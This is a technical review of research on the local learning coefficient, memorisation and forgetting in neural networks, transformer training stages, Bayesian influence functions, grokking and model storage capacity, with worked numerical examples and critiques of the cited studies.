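Memorised examples can affect the training loss and the population loss very differently. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" counts towards the training loss but has almost no weight in the population loss. If a direction in the weights serves only to store that label, moving along it doesn't change the population loss, so it adds nothing to the theoretical LLC. A network that has memorised many wrong labels may not be at a minimum of the population loss, in which case its theoretical LLC is undefined. A software licence that appears in thousands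 of files affects both losses, because the data source keeps producing it.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 training examples that share a direction with curvature 1, where one memorised example adds an average curvature of 0.1 along a second direction. Suppose the held-out examples do not use that second direction. The formula for a bowl-shaped loss then gives:

| | Shared direction | Memorised direction | Total |
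|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical LLC | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Estimate on training data ($n\beta = 145$, $\gamma = 1$) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Estimate on held-out data, same settings | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Estimate on training data ($n\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 300$) | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

An estimate of the learning coefficient on training data reflects both general structure and memorised examples, so a rise could come from either. An estimate on held-out data mostly excludes the memorised examples, but it may be negative, because a network that has memorised examples may not be at a minimum of the held-out loss. If both estimates are valid, the difference between them is more informative than either alone.

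Because the training loss is an average over examples, the training estimate is a sum in which each example contributes $\beta$ times the average rise in its own loss during sampling. With 50,000 pictures and $\beta = 1/\log n$, a mislabelled picture whose loss rises by 4.6 on average contributes about 0.4. With a million text sequences and $n\beta = 10$, a memorised passage with the same rise contributes 0.00005, which is too little to see on a curve for the whole network.

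Researchers can therefore average over a subset instead, such as the mislabelled pictures or planted passages. A high value means that small changes to the weights easily disturb the network's predictions on those examples. But predictions on a difficult example can be fragile even if the network never trained on it, so researchers need to compare the subset with a matched group of unseen examples. Some refined LLCs also restrict which data enter the loss.

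### Evidence from noisy labels and regularisation

Training on random labels would be the cleanest test. As the network fits the wrong labels, the estimate should rise on the training data but not on clean held-out data. There seem to be no published LLC figures for such an experiment.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* reports the corresponding split for a different measure, the information that a network's predictions carry about the wrong labels beyond what the true classes reveal. In 89 runs on MNIST, this measure rose on the training set as the network memorised more wrong labels, but stayed near zero on held-out pictures with newly drawn wrong labels. Its population value must be zero, because a randomly drawn wrong label depends only on the picture's true class.

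The same study tracked an entropy-based complexity score for the whole network. When more than 40% of the labels were wrong, the score peaked while the network was memorising them. But average confidence on the training set reached about 0.6 at nearly the same epoch, so it was unclear from the study whether the peak reflected memorisation or that level of confidence. A turning point in an LLC curve could be just as ambiguous.

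Lau and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that memorised examples raise the LLC itself. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, while the training loss reached zero in most runs. Among networks that all fit their training data, higher test accuracy means lower average counterfactual memorisation, so memorisation fell along with the LLC estimate. However, these settings also affect the curvature of the solution directly, so the correlation could have another cause.

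The tests on deep linear networks do not show whether estimating the LLC on the training data causes problems when a network memorises. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from doing this in those tests, but the labels came from a linear rule with almost no noise, so there was nothing to memorise.

### What the LLC adds to Fisher information

Ji and colleagues tested how much it matters in a real language model that the LLC can distinguish between kinds of flat direction. They used all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia 1B, divided the model into 144 components (attention heads and MLP layers), and moved the weights of one component at a time. The model's task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets.

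Ji and colleagues changed the usual method in two ways. They measured loss as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, so that every checkpoint was an exact minimum. They also kept only moves that barely changed those predictions.

Within this region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. For small moves, the average loss typically matched the Fisher approximation to within 0.04%. At $n\beta/\gamma = 10{,}000$, the Fisher matrix typically accounted for all but 0.03% of the LLC estimate. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on the Fisher eigenvalues, and was roughly half the number of directions with curvature above the cutoff.

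Even this count kept growing as the temperature fell, roughly as the 0.6 power of $n\beta/\gamma$, when it should have levelled off at the true LLC. It kept growing because there was no gap between the large and small eigenvalues.

The standard sampler detected something beyond curvature, but only by leaving the region around the checkpoint. It moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull toward the checkpoint strong enough to prevent this outweighed the loss, so the samples reflected only the pull. The signal beyond curvature came from how the loss grows far from the checkpoint, and it followed a trend that all the components shared.

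Counting directions can still give different results from adding up their curvatures, which gives the Fisher trace. Ji and colleagues compared both measures with the effect of removing a component. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's Fisher trace correlated about equally with changes in the effect of removing that component (0.51) and changes in the effect of removing a typical component (0.50). The count was more specific to the component, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.13. But for the 26 components that carry out the bracket task, the correlation between the count and the effect of removing each component was only 0.09.

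The Fisher trace of the components fell by a typical factor of 9.4 and rose again late in training, while the model improved at the task overall. This is another reason not to interpret a falling trace as forgetting.

The study covers one model and one artificial task. When Ji and colleagues used natural text containing brackets, the correlation at the final checkpoint between the components' LLC estimates and the effects of removing them fell from 0.64 to 0.16. They did not examine memorised passages, but their method would suit such passages. Comparing measurements on planted passages with those on matched passages that the model never saw would show whether memorising constrains additional directions and whether forgetting frees them again.

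## Learning-coefficient curves during transformer training

If memorising constrains more directions in the weights and forgetting frees them, both might show up in a plot of the LLC over training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the LLC at many checkpoints of two small transformers and used the turning points of the curves to divide training into stages.

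One was a language model with about 3 million weights, trained on part of the Pile, a large public text collection. Each of its two layers had eight attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other had about 50,000 weights and solved in-context regression problems like those Bernstein and colleagues used, inferring a hidden vector $t$ from the earlier pairs in each prompt. Here, however, every prompt had its own randomly drawn $t$, so the model had no fixed list of vectors to memorise.

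### Ten stages

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve lightly and marked its plateaus, where the slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. They used these plateaus as the boundaries between stages, then looked for changes in the models' behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned or lost |
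|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common three- and four-token phrases; begins to use token positions |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts zero whatever the prompt, the best guess without using the earlier pairs |
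| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Infers $t$ from the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets worse still on large inputs |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

Induction means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. If a text has mentioned "Jimmie Nicol" and "Jimmie" comes up again, the model predicts "Nicol". A previous-token head gives each token information about the token before it, and an induction head uses that information to find what followed "Jimmie" last time.

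The events do not match the stages exactly. The heads that later carried out induction had already begun to work together in LM2, and the previous-token heads kept developing through LM4.

### What a falling LLC means

The LLC fell in three of the ten stages. In the regression model, LR3 and LR4 together reversed about a third of the earlier rise. During these stages, many weights in the model's final normalisation layer went to zero, so its output depended on only a few internal dimensions. Weights that feed the unused dimensions can then change without affecting the output, which lowers the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues suggest this explains part of the fall.

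So the regression model became simpler and more specialised, improving on typical prompts while getting worse on unusual ones. Forgetting training examples is unlikely to have caused this, because the model had little to memorise and its loss on typical prompts kept falling.

The fall in LM3 is much smaller, about 3% of the earlier rise. Hoogland and colleagues could not explain it, but suggest it may involve interactions between heads. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied the same training run in more detail and reported settings that allow a rough check of whether forgotten passages could be responsible. The original estimates used $n\beta = 23$, so the fall of 1.57 means that random changes to the weights raised the average loss by 0.068 less than before. If this came entirely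 from memorised passages whose loss used to rise by 4.6 during sampling and no longer rose at all, those passages would have to make up about 1.5% of the text. By step 8,500, the model had trained on 850,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so 1.5% is about 13 million tokens, or more than four per weight. A model this small is very unlikely to have memorised that much.

The LM3 fall also depends on the random seed. Wang and colleagues trained three more models with different seeds, and in some of them the LLC of the whole model never fell at this point.

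The theory behind the stages does not fully explain why the LLC falls in some of them, which Hoogland and colleagues call an open problem. In the usual trade-off between fit and complexity, a learner given more data moves to a solution with lower loss and a higher LLC. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, describe how the LLC can fall instead. If two solutions have equal loss, terms that the free-energy formula leaves out can favour the complex one at first. Suppose those terms favour it by 15, and its LLC is higher by 2. The simple solution is then favoured once $2 \log n$ exceeds 15, at about 1,800 samples. This is again a result about Bayesian learners.

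Wang and colleagues also computed the trace of the loss's curvature matrix for the same language model run. The trace showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but did not separate LM2 from LM3. After LM4 it kept rising, while the LLC almost levelled off. The Fisher information trace had roughly the same shape, with more noise, so it too would have divided the training differently from the LLC. Wang and colleagues note that periods when the LLC rises and falls resemble the "memorisation" and "forgetting" phases that Achille and colleagues described, but they avoid those words because "their precise meaning is unclear".

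### Refined learning coefficients

The LLC of a whole model can hide opposite changes in its parts. Wang and colleagues therefore define two refinements:

- **The weight-refined LLC** allows only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, to move, and holds all the others fixed.
- **The data-refined LLC** measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the training data.

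One can also combine them. Suppose head A has a single weight $w_1$, head B has a single weight $w_2$, and the loss near the checkpoint is $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ on general text but only $w_1^2$ on code:

| Weights allowed to move | LLC on general text | LLC on code |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Head B | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Head B matters for general text but not for code. For real models, Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their exact values.

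They sorted the language model's 16 heads by function into two previous-token heads, two induction heads, one head that attended almost entirely to the current token, and 11 that they called multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent … from". Heads of the same type had weight-refined LLC curves of similar shape.

To count the multigrams stored in a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over the dataset (mean ablation). They then counted the different multigrams among the 1,000 token predictions that this harmed most. In the second layer, heads with higher LLCs stored more multigrams. Heads with lower LLCs followed simple rules, such as induction or closing a bracket.

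This is the most direct link between the LLC and stored content in a language model, though it covers only a few heads. A multigram such as "prevent … from" occurs in many documents, so, like the software licence, it has almost no counterfactual memorisation. The result shows that storing a list of common phrases takes more weight directions than storing a rule, but a passage that appears only once could behave differently.

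### Phrases that move between layers

Wang and colleagues also report the closest thing to forgetting in this line of work. Until about the end of LM3, heads in both layers seem to store simple multigrams independently. The first-layer heads then begin to lose some of them and instead pass information to second-layer heads, which handle more complex patterns such as nested brackets. Wang and colleagues call this the multigram circuit and give four kinds of evidence for it.

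A data-refined LLC used the predictions of a separately trained one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams, as its reference. For each head of the two-layer model, this LLC at first stayed close to the LLC on ordinary text. From around LM3 it fell below the LLC on ordinary text, and the first-layer multigram heads were among those with the largest gaps.

Ablating one first-layer head at step 8,500 mostly harmed predictions of word endings, as in "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By step 50,000, those words were no longer among the most affected predictions, and closing brackets had become prominent. Another first-layer head at first handled phrases like "years ago". By the end, a second-layer head handled those phrases instead, and the original head handled "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago".

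One second-layer head specialises in closing brackets. The researchers used patching to test whether it depends on the first-layer multigram heads. They ran the model with those heads ablated, saved the bracket head's output, then ran the intact model with only that output swapped in. On nested brackets, the swap raised the loss from about the point in training when they expected the first-layer heads to change role. On single brackets, it raised the loss somewhat during LM4 but had little effect by the end of LM5.

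A composition score measures how much a later head reads from the internal directions that an earlier head writes to. The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2 and rose together during LM4.

The patching result is the most convincing because it tests whether the bracket head uses the first-layer heads' output. It shows that the first-layer heads gained a role, but not that they lost anything.

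The evidence that information is lost is weaker. A word can drop off a head's list of 1,000 predictions because other words have become more sensitive, even if the head still helps to predict it. The data-refined LLC can also fall without any loss of information. As the two-layer model learns to do more than a one-layer model can, its predictions move away from the reference. The checkpoint is then no longer at a minimum of the loss function used in the estimate, which can lower the estimate.

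Even if the first-layer heads did lose these phrases, the model as a whole may not have forgotten them. It still predicted "years ago", for example, with the help of a different head. Tracking the whole model's loss on each phrase through LM3 and LM4 would show whether the model forgot any.

### Influence that changes during training

An LLC estimate averages the loss over many weights near a checkpoint, so it cannot show which examples help or harm each other. Lee and colleagues use similar random samples to measure this. Their Bayesian influence function (BIF) is

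$$\text{BIF}(i, j) = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\, \ell_j(w)\big)$$

where $\ell_i(w)$ and $\ell_j(w)$ are the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ at the sampled weights $w$. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the BIF is negative, and giving example $i$ more weight in training should lower the loss on $j$. If one tends to rise when the other falls, the BIF is positive and example $i$ harms $j$. For small random moves of equal size in every direction, the covariance is proportional to $g_i \cdot g_j$, the same dot product of gradients that determines interference.

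The BIF can change sign when a model moves from one kind of solution to another. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the sampled weights lies in a new region $V$ and the rest in an old region $U$. The covariance then splits into parts within the regions and a part between them:

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) = (1-\pi)\,\text{Cov}_U + \pi\,\text{Cov}_V + \pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})$$

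where $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in region $U$, and so on. The last term is zero when all the weights are in one region and largest in size when they are evenly split.

For instance, let both within-region covariances be 0.05. Moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers the average loss on $i$ from 1.0 to 0.2 and raises the loss on $j$ from 0.4 to 1.0. The product of the two differences is $0.8 \times (-0.6) = -0.48$.

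| Share of weights in the new region | Between-region term | BIF | Effect of $i$ on $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.050 | Helps |
| 0.05 | −0.023 | −0.027 | Helps |
| 0.2 | −0.077 | +0.027 | Harms |
| 0.5 | −0.120 | +0.070 | Harms most |
| 0.95 | −0.023 | −0.027 | Helps |
| 1 | 0 | −0.050 | Helps |

Within either region, training on $i$ helps $j$. During the transition, extra weight on $i$ also draws the model into the region where $j$ does worse, which outweighs the benefit. If $j$ is a training example the model had learned, its rising loss counts as forgetting. In principle, a peak in the BIF could therefore identify which examples cause the forgetting and when. Lee and colleagues did not test this on memorised examples.

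### The retraining check

A test of the theory used a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual animals. The dog's influence on the sparrow was helpful while the network was learning what animals have in common, but harmful while it was separating mammals from birds. Influence peaked at about the times when the network's internal representations of two groups split.

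To check this, Lee and colleagues retrained the network without the dog and compared the two networks' losses on every other object throughout training. The differences followed a similar pattern to the BIF. Some of this match arose because they had chosen the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining, but a separate mathematical derivation for this network gave the same pattern.

They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. This hurt learning of the cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. Both times matched turning points in the BIF. This is good evidence that an example's effect depends on when the network trains on it, at least in a network simple enough to solve on paper.

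### Influence in language models

Lee and colleagues then measured the average influence between types of token in Pythia 14M. Training on opening brackets at first helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this influence became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence among tokens that continue a repeated sequence began to strengthen as early as step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then weakened. An earlier study found that induction in Pythia models follows a similar course.

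The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the start of induction clearly, so the researchers trained another model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps. The influence between repeated tokens rose sharply as the induction heads formed, but a direct measure of induction in the heads began to rise slightly earlier. In this case, the BIF therefore did not detect the change before the direct measure did.

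The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in a 3-million-parameter transformer. Lee and colleagues quadrupled the weight of induction tokens in the loss for 500 steps, starting at a different step in each run. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order.

| Start of the extra weighting | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming |
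| Step 2,000 | Little change in when they formed |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Formed much sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

The harm from early weighting is surprising, because one would expect extra weight to help or at worst do nothing. In the unaltered run, the BIF between induction tokens was higher during the early windows and fell quickly during the later ones, as the theory predicts. But a simpler rule, that extra weight helps only shortly before the heads would form anyway, also fits the results. With one run per window, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also tested a general skill, so it doesn't show that the same timing applies to memorising a particular passage.

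### Stages identified after the fact

Hoogland and colleagues first located the stage boundaries and then searched for changes that matched them. The stages cover the whole run, so any change must fall within one of them, and a researcher who tries enough measures will probably find something for most stages. They found nothing for LM5 and LR5, which counts slightly in their favour. A stricter test would check whether the changes cluster within the stages more than they would within randomly placed boundaries.

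The boundaries also depend on how researchers estimate the LLC. When Wang and colleagues repeated the estimates on other kinds of text, the curve mostly kept its shape, but the fall in LM3 flattened out on some datasets and started earlier on others, at step 5,500 instead of 6,500. They think a change in $n\beta$ from 23 to 30 is the more likely reason. The 1,000-step shift is half the length of the stage, so it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to match the stage to forgetting events.

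No one has shown that these curves can predict a change before it happens. The closest result is Wang and colleagues' prediction about the two induction heads, which had nearly equal LLCs on general text. One had a much higher LLC on code, so they predicted that it would specialise in patterns common in code. Ablation showed that this head did matter more for punctuation and other structural text. This supports using the refined LLC to infer what a component does, but not to forecast what a model will learn or forget next.

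Another limitation is that the models in these experiments are small, with between 50,000 and 14 million weights, apart from the even smaller linear network. The language model that Hoogland and colleagues used also has no MLP layers. Eichin and colleagues found that memorised text in Pythia depended heavily on those layers, so this model may lack an important place to store passages.

### No joint record of forgetting and the LLC

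No published study seems to record both the forgetting of individual examples and the LLC in the same training run. Daga and Ramu logged every picture's history in their image classifiers, and *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses language models could reproduce, but neither study estimated the LLC. Many of the language models kept forgetting some addresses and memorising others throughout training. Some forgotten addresses became extractable again when later training data shared short sequences of tokens with them.

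If forgetting goes on throughout training, a single falling stage in an LLC curve is unlikely to mark a forgetting phase. The rate of forgetting might still change at the stage boundaries. To test this, researchers could train a small model on data with planted passages, keep matched passages out of training, and save frequent checkpoints. They would fix the stage boundaries from the LLC curve before looking at recall, then compare the rate of forgetting on either side of each boundary. They could then repeat the run with several seeds. If the boundaries move between seeds, the repeated runs would show whether changes in the rate of forgetting move with them or stay at the same training steps.

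## Changes between memorising and general solutions

When a language model forgets a planted passage, it loses one answer among millions. Some small networks change much more, switching from stored answers to a general rule or the reverse. In a few of these networks, researchers have worked out the exact rule, and others have estimated the LLC before and after the change. These networks provide a cleaner test of the LLC than a language model, where many developments overlap.

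### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no information about size or order. One network, trained on half of a table, got almost every training entry right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all the other entries right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

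The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When networks learned a table for combining permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the table used for training, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time.

The delay also depends on how training is set up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on arithmetic. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the size of the initial weights controls whether grokking happens.

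### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and used all of these at every step, so one epoch was one step. The finished network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

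$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\Big)$$

where $k$ takes only five values, the key frequencies, and $\alpha_k$ is a constant for each. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, but no wrong answer scores that highly at all five.

Stored answers have no such pattern and are spread over all the frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues could track the rule and the stored answers separately. At each checkpoint, they measured the loss after removing all but the key frequencies from the output, and the loss on the training data after removing just the key frequencies.

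| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss without the key frequencies | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Loss with only the key frequencies | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |

The general rule grows for thousands of steps before test accuracy improves. During circuit formation, the network starts to rely on the rule even for the training pairs. The total size of the weights falls in this phase, then falls sharply during cleanup, when weight decay removes the stored answers that were making the network's predictions on new pairs worse.

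The training settings fit this account. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, any component of the weights that the training loss no longer maintains would halve about every 690 steps, leaving 1% of it after the 4,600 steps of cleanup. Test loss stayed high throughout the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, so the training loss was presumably still maintaining many of the stored answers until the rule was strong enough to replace them.

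The network loses its stored answers during cleanup, but measures based on training accuracy cannot detect this. Training accuracy stays at 100%, so no forgetting events occur. Counterfactual memorisation falls sharply, because before cleanup the network usually gets a pair right only if that pair was in its training data, and afterwards it gets the pair right either way.

These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regulariser, but the network that Power and colleagues trained for a million steps grokked without weight decay. The longer run or the noise from small batches may explain the difference. Researchers can compute the two measures only once they know the finished network's key frequencies, so they can use them to explain a change afterwards but not to predict it.

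### Efficiency and ungrokking

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay favours the rule. They call a circuit (the part of a network that carries out one computation) efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A rule works for new examples without any change, so the size of the weights it needs does not depend on the size of the training set, whereas storing answers requires larger weights with every added example.

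If a network needs 500 units of squared weight to implement the rule and half a unit to store each answer, storing the answers takes less weight below 1,000 training examples, and the rule takes less above that. Grokking happens when the training set is larger than this critical size and the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises the answers.

The theory also predicts the reverse change, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a set well below the critical size. Test accuracy fell as stored answers replaced the rule. Near the critical size, they found networks whose test accuracy improved late and only partly, in one case to 83%.

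In ungrokking, the network forgets examples it was once trained on. The pairs that researchers remove from the training set become ordinary test pairs, so the network should start getting many of them wrong because it has lost the rule. Weight decay is enough to cause this, without any new data or contradictory answers.

### Does the network move to the simpler solution?

If the rule has a lower LLC than the stored answers and both fit the data, the free-energy formula says that a Bayesian learner should favour the rule. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tests whether it does, using addition modulo $p$ and a two-layer network whose $K$ hidden neurons square their inputs. It derives a formula for each kind of solution:

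$$\tfrac{1}{2}p(2p-1) \;\le\; \lambda_{\text{stored}} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}pK \qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{rule}} = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$$

The formula for stored answers assumes that the hidden neurons keep their random starting weights and only the output weights change during training. The formula for the rule counts $3p-1$ free directions per neuron. Each neuron has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights, but one direction is not free because scaling one set up and the other down to match leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged.

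With the study's main settings, $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, the LLC is between 2,783 and 27,136 for the stored answers and 80,896 for the rule. Under these formulas, the rule is therefore the more complex solution, which is the opposite of the study's claim.

If many neurons duplicated one another, the rule's LLC would be lower, and with fewer than about 344 distinct neurons it would drop below the upper limit for stored answers. But the measured LLC of finished networks grew in proportion to their width, and the study concludes that a wide network is not just a small one with spare neurons. The formulas are also hard to compare, because the one for stored answers lets only the output weights vary. Support for a simpler solution therefore has to come from the measurements.

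Averaged over 100 random seeds, the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimate rose to a peak while the network fitted its training data but generalised poorly, then fell as validation accuracy rose. Training accuracy barely changed during the fall. The pattern held for other values of $p$, other widths and other training settings. Higher learning rates gave a lower peak and a shorter delay before the network generalised.

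During grokking, the trace of the curvature matrix followed the LLC closely, so the LLC added little information beyond ordinary curvature. The two diverged only after the network had generalised, when the LLC continued to fall and the trace began to rise. The estimator's settings ($n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 5$) may partly explain the similarity during grokking, because directions with a curvature well below 0.17 barely affect the estimate.

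The fall in the trace is relevant to the dispute about Fisher information. Growing confidence cannot have caused it, because these networks were trained with squared error. Here, a rise and fall in curvature did accompany the loss of stored answers. However, smaller weights could still explain part of the fall, and the networks forgot no training examples.

The measurements support the claim that this kind of network ends in a less complex region than the one it passes through earlier. They do not show that the lower LLC causes the move. Weight decay would favour an efficient rule whatever its LLC, and the study acknowledges that its theory describes a Bayesian learner, not gradient descent.

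### Free energy and the time to grok

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a stronger claim, that free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The hypothesis borrows its form from the Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions:

$$r \propto e^{\beta\,\Delta F}$$

where $r$ is the number of steps between memorising and generalising, $\Delta F$ is the difference in free energy between those two points, and $\beta$ is a constant that depends on the training settings.

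Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, $\log r$ tended to fall as $\Delta F$ rose, but the fitted line explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada calls this consistent with the hypothesis. But the formula as printed predicts that $\log r$ rises with $\Delta F$ if $\beta$ is positive. The paper also defines $\Delta F$ as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which should be positive when free energy drops, but states that $\Delta F$ is negative. The result is therefore hard to count as support for the hypothesis.

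Another weakness of the analogy is that the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states. Lakkapragada leaves estimating barriers to future work.

A second experiment used 60 very small networks that learn to compress their inputs, and detected changes from sudden drops in the loss. The fitted line sloped upwards with one method of detecting the drops and downwards with another, so Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. The paper also mentions an unpublished test on sine waves in which a wide memorising network had a lower LLC than a general solution. The two networks had different architectures, but the result is another reason not to treat a high LLC as a sign of memorisation.

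### How many bits a network can store

The networks that grok can store all their training answers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a dataset is too large to store. They measured memorisation as how many more bits a trained model saves when compressing its training data than a reference model of the data source would save.

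"How much do language models memorize?" first measured memorisation in models trained on random strings of tokens, which contain nothing to generalise from. As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

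One of their models had 6.86 million weights and stored about 25.1 million bits at 16-bit precision:

$$\frac{25.1 \text{ million bits}}{6.86 \text{ million weights}} \approx 3.66 \text{ bits per weight}, \qquad \frac{25.1 \text{ million bits}}{8} \approx 3.1 \text{ megabytes}$$

The weights take up 13.7 megabytes, so the model can store random data in a little under a quarter of that space. If each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, it would contain $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits, and about 35,700 strings would fill the model.

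When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised up to their capacity, and those trained on still larger datasets memorised less. They describe this as the start of grokking. Because they compared separate models trained on datasets of different sizes, their result shows that a model with too much data to store relies more on general patterns, but not that a single model stores examples and later loses them.

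The same arithmetic explains why large models retain so little from a single exposure. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 28.8 billion bits. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token, or 0.1 bits for a 50-token passage. A model can still store some passages in full if it stores almost nothing about the others. The estimate assumes that the capacity per weight measured on much smaller models holds at this size.

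### Spare capacity is not enough

A network large enough to memorise every training answer may still learn the general rule first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime, using half of the pairs as training data. For the prime 113, that is 6,328 answers, or about 43,300 bits. Their models could store 0.785 bits per weight, much less than the figure for random strings, though the tasks and architectures differ. At that rate, about 55,000 weights are enough to store the whole training set.

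Models somewhat larger than this still generalised without delay. To find out why, Song and Ye measured how long each model took to learn the division rule and how long it took to fit the same amount of data with random labels. Consistent grokking began close to, but not exactly at, the size where memorising became faster than learning the rule.

Memorising time depended almost entirely on $f$, the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill:

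$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\, e^{11.1 f} \text{ epochs}$$

A model with twice the capacity needed to store the dataset takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise it, while a model with five times the first one's capacity takes about 37. Larger models therefore memorise a fixed dataset much faster, as Tirumala and colleagues found for language models.

Song and Ye also fitted a formula for the time to generalise, and predicted that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, no size they tried grokked with all ten random seeds. This is a good test because they had fitted the formulas only to primes up to 139.

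### A rule first and stored answers later

Some networks instead change from a general solution to a memorising one. For example, the regression transformer that Bernstein and colleagues studied became worse at new problems as it memorised the vectors in its training set. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains a similar change in a two-layer transformer that learned to predict Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one.

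Every training sequence came from one of a fixed set of chains with ten states each. The transformer could predict the next state in either of two ways:

- **General rule:** count which states have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. This works for any chain.
- **Stored chains:** work out which training chain produced the sequence, and use that chain's stored probabilities. This needs a shorter sequence but fails on new chains.

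Stored chains therefore give a lower training loss if the network can learn them. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went straight from a crude guess based on overall frequencies to storing the chains. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, it learned the general rule first and later switched to storing the chains. The time before this switch grew steeply as the number of chains approached 7,000, and above that number the rule should last indefinitely.

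The threshold near 94 depends on whether the network learns the general rule or memorises faster. Gibson and colleagues made the network learn the general rule more slowly without changing what it could represent, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. These interventions are stronger evidence for the dependence than a correlation between learning times.

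The threshold near 7,000 probably depends on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into probabilities lowered the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten. Changing the part that identifies the chain made little difference.

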